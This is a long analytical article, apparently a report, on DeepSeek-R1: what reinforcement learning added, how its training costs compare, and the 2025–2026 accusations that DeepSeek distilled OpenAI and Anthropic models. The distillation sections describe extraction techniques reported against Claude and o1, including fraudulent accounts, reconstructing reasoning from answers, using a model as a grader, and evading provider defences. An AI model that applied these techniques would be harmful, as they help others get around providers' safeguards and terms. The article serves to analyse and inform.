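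These examples were specific to Countdown. The team also continued Llama's pre-training on ordinary mathematical web text selected to contain more of the four habits, and afterwards Llama improved as much as Qwen had.

The same reward and a similar budget did much less for a Llama model of the same size, so TinyZero's $30 result depended partly on the model it started from. Models with the same score before training can also improve by very different amounts. Mao and colleagues found two saved versions of OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

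### Where the "aha moment" came from

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "Let's check if we made an error". This cast doubt on the "aha moment", which had seemed to show R1-Zero discovering reflection through trial and error. R1-Zero used this kind of language more often than its base model, but its responses that did so weren't necessarily more accurate.

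*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. Eighteen of these were trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still hardly used the word. The 32-billion-weight Open-Reasoner-Zero model wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The accuracy gains are probably inflated, because the prompt made some of the base models score badly at first, but this doesn't affect the word counts.

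Olmo 3 has public versions from each stage, so the researchers could see when the word arrived:

| Stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After pre-training | 0.04 |
| After mid-training, which included reasoning examples | 4.0 |
| Finished base model | about 5 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 12.7 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the habit but didn't create it. R1-Zero's increase in reflective words fits the same pattern, since Liu and colleagues found that its base model already produced them. The absence of "wait" doesn't show that the other 17 models never reconsidered anything, because a model can check its work without writing the word.

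Researchers also disagree about whether these changes of direction help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they were rare and that responses containing them were less accurate. But models probably change direction more often when they are struggling, which alone would lower the accuracy of those responses. *AhaPro* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the first and last answers within the same response. On a set of rebus puzzles, every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, so reconsidering can help, but the size of the gain varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 4.5% to 15.9%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash only went from 42.2% to 42.8%.

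### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities its base model lacks or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, the model has become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Zeng and colleagues reported that their training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points. They took this as strong evidence that the training did more than pick out responses the base model already favoured.

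Outsiders can't settle the question with models like Qwen because they don't know what the base model was trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore built tiny models of 100 million weights from scratch. They pre-trained the models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted a response as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

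On problems of the lengths covered in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't work as well.

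The models also needed some relevant pre-training. In another experiment, the researchers moved the problems to a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, the skills carried over, even though the pre-training examples from that setting were all very simple. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

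These experiments offer a sensible way to reconcile the two sides, since studies that find no new abilities often use mathematics and code that the base model already knows well. But the experiments can't show whether a real exam covers material that a real model already knows well, and models this small may not behave like R1.

Other groups did reproduce the method. Training with correct rewards improved models on newly generated arithmetic problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's gains carried over to an exam written after its base model was trained. The method also works on models outside the Qwen family. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's score on MATH-500 from 52.3% to 84.9%, after mid-training that included examples of reasoning.

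The size of the gains was much harder to reproduce. Lucky runs, low starting scores and leaked test questions had inflated many of the small models' results. These doubts apply less to R1, which scored 75% on the 2025 AIME.

Rewarding correct answers mostly strengthens habits the model learned in earlier training, though it may also let the model combine them to solve harder problems. This casts doubt on the popular explanation that the reward makes a model discover reflection on its own.

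## What DeepSeek-R1 cost to train

Published figures for the cost of R1 range from $294,000 to about $1.6 billion, mostly because they cover different expenses. The lowest covers the computing that turned a finished base model into R1. Another, $5.576 million, covers the training of DeepSeek-V3, which supplied that base model. The highest is an outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending on servers, which it shares with a hedge fund and also uses to serve customers. The argument that reasoning RL is cheap depends on the lowest figure, which DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025, so the public dispute that January was about the other figures.

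### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying GPU-hours by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The V3 rows below come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the others come from the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
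| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $2 rate per GPU-hour is notional. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers and did more than this one training run. At $3 an hour, the same work would cost $8.4 million for V3 and $441,000 for R1, so GPU-hours are a better unit for comparison than dollars. DeepSeek said that the V3 total leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

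R1-Zero trained on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or the 101,000 GPU-hours in the table. R1 trained on the same number for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Some news reports in September 2025 left out the R1-Zero run. Jacobs, in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, wrote on the technology site TechSpot that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 chips at a cost of $294,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $82,000. The other $212,000 paid for R1-Zero, which supplied R1's first examples of reasoning, and for the supervised data.

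The cost of training R1 from scratch, which neither total gives, includes the V3 base model but not V3's own post-training. It comes to 2.93 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million. This figure excludes the cost of an early R1-series model that supplied reasoning examples for V3's post-training, because DeepSeek's V3 total covers only V3's training.

### How $6 million became the price of R1

DeepSeek's January paper on R1 did not report how much computing the training took. The company had published a cost figure only for V3, a month earlier, and journalists rounded it up and applied it to R1. Eleven days after R1's release, Patel and colleagues described "$6M" as the main headline of the week.

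The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* was still repeating the mistake in April 2026, reporting that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million in two months. V3's pre-training took a little under two months, and the R1-Zero and R1 runs together took less than 12 days. The $6 million figure happens to be close to the combined cost of the base model and R1, though the people who cite it aren't referring to that total.

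Comparisons with American companies misled people more. Many people said DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost its American competitors billions, which compares the cost of one training run with everything a company spends. Jacobs made a similar mistake by comparing R1's $294,000, which doesn't include the cost of training a foundation model, with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training his company's foundation models had cost much more than $100 million.

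NVIDIA's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. The National puts the loss in market value at nearly $590 billion. The V3 cost figure had been public for a month, so it can't explain the timing by itself. By late January DeepSeek had also released R1, which matched o1 in mathematics, and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its chain of thought, which o1 did not.

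R1 was also very cheap to use, but its low price is poor evidence of a low training cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin and thought DeepSeek was selling close to cost. Patel and colleagues also believed DeepSeek was making no money on R1, and noted that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month earlier, was even cheaper.

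Investors reacted very differently to DeepSeek's next major model, V4, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4*, from the newsletter weijinresearch (2026), reports that NVIDIA's shares rose more than 4% that day and its value went firmly above $5 trillion.

### Checking the GPU-hours

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's cost. Erdil tested this with figures from the V3 report:

1. At the usual 6 operations per active weight per token, 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
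2. An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Over 55 days, 2,048 of them could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵.
3. DeepSeek therefore used about 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity.

If DeepSeek had hidden most of its GPU-hours, the reported hours would look improbably productive, but a rate of 23% is unimpressive. Epoch AI concluded that what needed explaining was why V3 had cost so much. Erdil attributed the cost to communication between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. These sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs must constantly exchange data. Erdil calculated that one of the several transfers each token needs would have taken a total of 11 days over ordinary network links. All the transfers together could have taken longer than the whole training run if DeepSeek had not sent most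 of the data while the chips were calculating and placed experts that work on the same token near each other. The H800 made this harder because NVIDIA's main cutback for the Chinese market was to slow the links between chips.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to estimate that V3 required about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's figure, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

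Both checks rely on DeepSeek's description of its own model. Anyone can count V3's weights, because DeepSeek released them, but as Amodei noted, outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, the pre-training would have cost twice as much. Erdil found no sign of this, and 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of V3's size. So V3's cost figure is well supported, though not proven.

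Erdil's estimate for the reinforcement learning was less accurate, as he had warned it might be. DeepSeek's later disclosure makes it possible to see where it went wrong:

| R1-Zero's training | Erdil's estimate, January 2025 | From DeepSeek's disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-seconds per rollout | 3.4 | 68 |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

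Erdil assumed about 100 times too many rollouts, but each actual rollout took about 20 times as much GPU time as he thought, so the errors largely cancelled out. Some of the extra time was probably due to responses longer than the 4,000 tokens he assumed. But even if responses averaged 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero's run used only about 2% of its chips' theoretical capacity. That is less than a tenth of the share DeepSeek used in pre-training, and Erdil had considered 5% unrealistically low.

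A likely reason is that GPUs that had finished shorter responses may have had little to do while longer ones were still being written. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, so the run consisted of about 650 rounds of 18 minutes each. A response that reached the 32,768-token cap would take 11 minutes to write at 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. Reasoning RL was still cheap in this case, but estimates that count only operations can understate its cost by a factor of ten.

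### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and falling costs

The most useful American comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei, whose company trained it, said it cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. He also denied rumours that its training used a larger, more expensive model. If "a few" means three, Sonnet cost about $30 million, and V3 cost a bit less than a fifth of that.

Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, and Amodei argued that a saving of this size was normal over that time, describing DeepSeek as "on-trend at best". He thought even an eightfold saving would have been on trend. An eighth of $30 million is $3.75 million, which is less than V3 cost.

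This conclusion depends on Amodei's guess that costs fall about fourfold a year. In 2020 his team put the yearly gain from better algorithms at a factor of only 1.68, although that didn't include better hardware or more efficient use of it. At that rate, with V3 still a factor of two behind the American models, the expected saving would be about 3.4 times, which would put V3 ahead of the trend. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek. But Patel and colleagues cite a fourfold rate too, and Erdil thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. V3 was probably good engineering that arrived about when expected. Amodei thought the unusual part was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

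Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, gave a more generous estimate. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* reports his rough figures, which are that DeepSeek's models trail the American leaders by about 10% in capability and cost 5–10% as much. He credited habits that DeepSeek's engineers had brought from quantitative trading, such as careful scheduling and management of GPU memory. His estimate is hard to compare with Amodei's because it doesn't separate the cost of training a model from the cost of using it.

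### The $1.6 billion estimate

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong, though they did not dispute the arithmetic. They compared it to mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million, with over $500 million of the total spent on GPUs.

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, spun off DeepSeek in 2023. It had bought 10,000 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. The two companies still share staff and chips. Patel and colleagues say that the GPUs they counted are used for trading, research and customer service as well as training, so the full $1.6 billion can't be counted as the cost of R1.

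Owning chips costs far more than renting them for one job. Amodei's figure of $1 billion for 50,000 Hopper chips is $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, while DeepSeek's figure for V3 covers less than two months' use of them. Running all 50,000 chips for a year would provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3 and R1 together used 2.9 million, less than 1% of that. If Amodei's estimate is even roughly right, nearly all of DeepSeek's computing went to something other than the two runs whose cost it published.

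### How many chips DeepSeek had

The evidence for 50,000 chips is weaker than the figure's frequent repetition suggests. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that they "believe" DeepSeek had access to about that many, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. They referred readers to their firm's own model of the chip market for the details. Amodei took his breakdown of the chips from SemiAnalysis, and Jacobs took the total from it, so neither adds independent support. Amodei had said "50,000 H100s" in some interviews, which he later corrected. The difference matters because the H20 is much less useful for training than the H100.

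DeepSeek's papers mention far fewer chips: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1, and an unspecified number of A100s for early experiments. According to Jacobs, the September 2025 disclosure was the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s. None of this contradicts the larger estimate, because the papers list only the chips used in particular runs.

NVIDIA said that DeepSeek had complied with export controls, which conflicts with the claim about H100s but does not establish how many chips DeepSeek had. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in the matter, and Patel and colleagues did not publish evidence of particular shipments. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had tens of thousands of GPUs between them, counting the A100s, and that the number of H100s is unknown.

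The main figures compare as follows:

| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | R1-Zero, supervised data and R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* | Consistent with the chips and hours reported, but unaudited |
| About $1 million | The same work, estimated before DeepSeek disclosed it | Epoch AI | Superseded |
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Well supported by two outside checks, except for the number of tokens |
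| About $5.9 million | V3's base model plus R1 | Sum of DeepSeek's figures | As good as its parts |
| A few tens of millions | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei | A rounded figure from the company's head |
| About $1 billion | Buying 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei | A rough price for an unconfirmed number of chips |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers, for every purpose | Patel and colleagues | Plausible in scale, but based on unpublished data |

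### Costs that no figure includes

DeepSeek has not published the cost of the experiments that led to R1. The largest omission is probably the trials on smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the team prepared on A100s with a model of about 30 billion weights, and that promising results gave it the confidence to move to the full-sized model, but doesn't give the GPU-hours used. The table of costs also omits the failed runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, the abandoned work on PRMs and tree search, and the long reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B. It leaves out the training of the six distilled students too, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for one of them, all six would have taken only about 6,000 GPU-hours.

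V3 had a similar history. Its final run never had to go back to an earlier saved version, so the published hours don't leave out any time lost to restarts. But Patel and colleagues report that a team spent several months developing one of V3's key components, a way of reducing the memory the model needs for long texts.

Ettinger and colleagues describe costs of this kind for Olmo 3, an openly documented project. They cite V3's $5.576 million as an example of the single dollar figure that developers usually give, but report elapsed time instead. They had to run several reinforcement learning experiments for each base model because little theory exists to predict which settings will work. A set of preference-training runs that should have taken 18 hours took several days because the cluster was unstable. Testing the model between stages also used a significant amount of computing.

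DeepSeek also had to pay its staff. Patel and colleagues put their number at about 150 and report that the company allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at an average of $100,000 each, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, over twice the cost of computing for V3 and R1 together. Human annotators also rewrote examples for R1's training data and checked the model's reasoning. DeepSeek may also have paid for data. Its model card for V4 lists licensed third-party material among its sources, though that doesn't show whether it paid for any of V3's data.

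These omissions matter greatly for estimating what it would take to build a company like DeepSeek, but less for the claim that reasoning RL was cheap in January 2025. A developer that already had a strong base model, a cluster and a working method could make a model like R1 with about 147,000 more GPU-hours. DeepSeek spent an unknown additional amount finding the method, but publishing it spared other developers much of that expense.

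### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. The National reported that their cost was unclear. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does give the numbers of weights and tokens, which allow a rough estimate if each operation took as much GPU time as it had for V3:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations | Estimated H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
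|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $16 million |

These estimates cover pre-training only and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. DeepSeek changed the architecture and may have used faster chips. Training was also less stable than V3's, and DeepSeek had to return to earlier saved versions and add a safeguard that slowed training by about 20% whenever it was active. Post-training was more elaborate than R1's. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or programming, using supervised examples and then GRPO. It then combined the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation.

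Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026, before the model's release, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained it on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026), a Russian report on the claim, notes that the official offered no evidence and would not explain how the government knew. DeepSeek declined to comment. The National wrote in April that V4 was trained on Huawei chips. But according to Data Phoenix, DeepSeek reports training on licensed NVIDIA GPUs and using Huawei's chips to validate the design.

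Later news fits DeepSeek's version better than The National's. In November 2026, OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reported industry talk that DeepSeek would start pre-training on Huawei's Ascend 950DT at the end of the year, which would hardly be news if it had already pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. The article doesn't establish whether any of the NVIDIA chips were Blackwells.

DeepSeek's fundraising gives a better idea of what the whole company costs to run. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. OhmyNews reports that it raised over 50 billion yuan in June, apparently in the same round, and about 100 billion yuan more in October, for a total of roughly $22 billion. Most of the money will reportedly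 go towards its own data centre drawing at least a gigawatt, chips bought in bulk, and the design of a chip to run its models. On 16 November, DeepSeek began limiting free users' daily use because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

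## Whether R1 was copied from OpenAI's models

DeepSeek's $294,000 is the cost of teaching a base model to reason only if R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If it learned from o1's outputs, the figure is the cost of imitating a model that another company had paid to create, like the $450 quoted for Sky-T1. That would also weaken the claim that several companies can make reasoning models on their own, because a company that can only copy OpenAI needs a new OpenAI model for each new model of its own.

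### The allegation of January 2025

OpenAI made its accusation in the Financial Times nine days after R1's release. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI claimed to have seen evidence of distillation, a breach of its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. OpenAI declined to give details of the evidence, according to investingLive (2025).

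David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated the charge (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). He was describing evidence that he said OpenAI had, so his statement isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, were also investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data.

According to the South China Morning Post (2025), the accusation was that DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT models to train both V3 and R1. This could mean that DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from an ordinary chatbot such as GPT-4o, which would have helped with general tasks like writing and following instructions, or that it trained R1 on reasoning from o1. Only the second would make R1 a case of cheap imitation, and OpenAI's public statements didn't settle which it meant. A company can discover a method independently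 and still copy some data, but the credit that OpenAI's Mark Chen gave DeepSeek that same week fits poorly with the idea that R1 was mainly a copy.

### DeepSeek's answer

In September 2025, during peer review, DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper, they say they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers add that they did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, for which developers often save their best data.

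DeepSeek's description of its data makes it possible to list the places where OpenAI's text could have entered:

| Part of the training | Source of the data, according to DeepSeek | How OpenAI's text could have got in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Web pages and e-books | Answers that people had posted online |
| R1-Zero | Problems with checkable answers | Through the base model |
| R1's cold start | R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten by people and by DeepSeek-V3 | Through V3, or in examples DeepSeek did not disclose |
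| 600,000 reasoning samples | Correct responses from Dev2 | In examples DeepSeek did not disclose |
| 200,000 general samples | Partly V3's own fine-tuning data | Through that data |

DeepSeek's denial is narrower than OpenAI's accusation because it covers reasoning examples but not the general samples that R1 inherited from V3. Both companies could be telling the truth if DeepSeek used GPT-4o's answers to train V3 as a chatbot but never used o1's reasoning.

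R1-Zero is the best reason to doubt that o1's reasoning mattered much to R1's performance. It had no worked solutions to imitate after pre-training, yet it scored within two points of R1 on the 2024 AIME. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used o1's reasoning in R1's later training, it could have added very little in mathematics. It could have helped more in programming, where R1 had a much larger lead over R1-Zero.

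This argument relies on DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1-Zero. The model's output, which switched languages mid-thought and was hard to read, gives that account some support. A model secretly fine-tuned on tidy examples from OpenAI would probably have written more clearly.

### What o1 could still give away

Copying o1 directly was difficult because OpenAI hid its chain of thought, so other developers couldn't fine-tune a model on it. For the same reason, web pages could have contained many of o1's answers but very little of its raw reasoning.

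Developers still had several ways around this. They could have another model expand the summaries into full reasoning, as the *O1 Replication Journey* team did with o1-mini two months before R1 came out. They could also give a model a finished answer and ask it to write the reasoning that might have led there. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek doing this with Claude. The resulting reasoning is plausible and can serve as a training example, though it may differ from the reasoning that originally produced the answer. The s1 team got large gains from training on examples even though nearly half of them had wrong answers.

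A model's final answers are useful for training another model even without the reasoning behind them. A developer could take o1's answer to a problem that has no published solution, treat it as correct and reward its own model for matching it. The developer's model would work out its own reasoning, but its reward would still depend on o1. A stronger model can also grade responses. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way too, giving it grading tasks that made it act as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

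The price would not have been much of an obstacle. R1's cold start used thousands of examples. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, 5,000 examples of 6,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens, would have cost DeepSeek $1,800. So the hidden chain of thought made copying less direct and the copies less faithful, but it doesn't rule out copying.

### A base model older than o1

V3 came out three months after o1, so its base model's training data could have included some of o1's output from the web. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on Qwen2-Math-7B avoids this problem, because Alibaba released that base model a month before OpenAI announced o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

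This rules out the idea that reinforcement learning works only on a base model that has already absorbed o1's reasoning. Leaked test questions are not a good explanation either. The 2025 exam took place six months after Alibaba released the model, and DeepSeek's version led Alibaba's by 13.5 points on it, almost as much as on the 2024 exam. The gain also looks too large to have come from useless rewards, which raised a later Qwen mathematics model's score on the 2025 exam by at most 4.5 points.

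But Alibaba's training data could have included text from older OpenAI models such as GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning works without any help from OpenAI. The resulting model also performs far worse than R1. R1's larger and better base model is the obvious explanation, but the experiment can't confirm that.

The control shows that copying isn't needed to explain the basic effect. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek didn't copy, because it can't show what DeepSeek put into R1, and a company with a working method might still copy.

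### Outside judgements

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replications suggested that the training method was good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That endorsement is limited, because researchers usually can't prove in a publication what they left out of their training data.

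Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that reinforcement learning needs a base model that already guesses reasonably well. V3's base model was already better than GPT-4o at reasoning problems. According to the article, some of this ability may have come from outputs from other companies' models on the web. If so, OpenAI's models contributed to R1 indirectly, by improving its first guesses.

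A critical commentary on the Nature paper objects that its disclosure of training data is opaque. The commentary's author introduces it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, on Springer Nature Communities. The complaint is fair, because without the data outsiders can't search for OpenAI's text and have to judge DeepSeek's denial by whether the method works.

Independent reproductions help answer this question, some more than others. DAPO matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight result using public problems and an answer checker, which shows that DeepSeek's score at that size did not require o1's outputs during reinforcement learning. But DAPO's base model, Qwen2.5, came out in the same month as o1, and Alibaba has not published its training data, so the presence of OpenAI's text can't be ruled out. The cleanest evidence comes from tiny models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained from scratch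 without web text, which still improved through reinforcement learning. Nobody outside DeepSeek has run the method at R1's size on a base model known to be free of OpenAI's text.

On this evidence, R1 most likely learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model whose online training data included some answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American notes that most other language models have also been trained on such answers. It is still unclear whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's answers for R1's general chat skills, but this matters much less for the argument about using reinforcement learning to train reasoning.

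### The accusations of 2026

The dispute returned in February 2026, mostly over newer models. On 12 February, OpenAI sent the US House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences and that DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says OpenAI released the memo publicly.

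Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes more of it. OpenAI said that Chinese developers reached its models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, and that they had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. These claims concern the year after R1's release and add little to the case about R1 itself.

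Anthropic gave figures eleven days later. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |

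Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and found that the accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. This is much more detail than OpenAI gave in January 2025, though outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

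DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Those exchanges could still matter, since the s1 team achieved so much with 1,000 examples, but their number doesn't show how much any model gained from them. Anthropic's post is also about Claude rather than OpenAI's models. In it, Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and doesn't claim that R1 was trained on the results.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say DeepSeek began its campaign no later than late 2024 and used it to train R1 and V3.

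The details don't support that claim well for the original R1. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but o1 is not among them. Most of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period ended. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, but neither is a reasoning model. The skills listed include legal work, creative writing and question answering, but not mathematics. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025 under the same names. If so, the advisory could be right about those versions and still be poor evidence about the model released in January.

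The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That data need not have cost much, since even a billion tokens at o1's price would have come to $60,000, about 1% of the figure. DeepSeek would have saved more by relying on the research that went into the American models, which its own GPU-hours could never have included.

### Policy and replies

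By the spring of 2026, some people in Washington were treating the allegation about R1 as established. In testimony for a House hearing in April, Mahmood (2026) said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack and that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve R1. The paper does describe supervised data, but it attributes the reasoning examples to DeepSeek's own models.

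The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. He warned that they let competitors release products that appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and strip out safety measures, according to ASIS International. The September advisory recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Altering responses would make the copied data less useful, but legitimate customers who were wrongly suspected could also get worse answers.

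Anthropic used its findings to defend export controls on chips. It argued that observers had mistaken copied capabilities for proof that Chinese companies could get around the controls through innovation, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The first argument may apply to some later models, but the evidence about R1 gives it little support. The second is true of a programme that uses an American model to guide long reinforcement learning runs, but much less true of ordinary distillation, which needs few chips.

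*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI companies. The article and Computer Weekly both point out that American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware also cites a report of distillation by an American company. Thinking Machines reportedly used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

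By October, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Blocking accounts may not stop distillation, because developers can also buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the models.

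## 2025 and 2026: how fast other developers trained reasoning models

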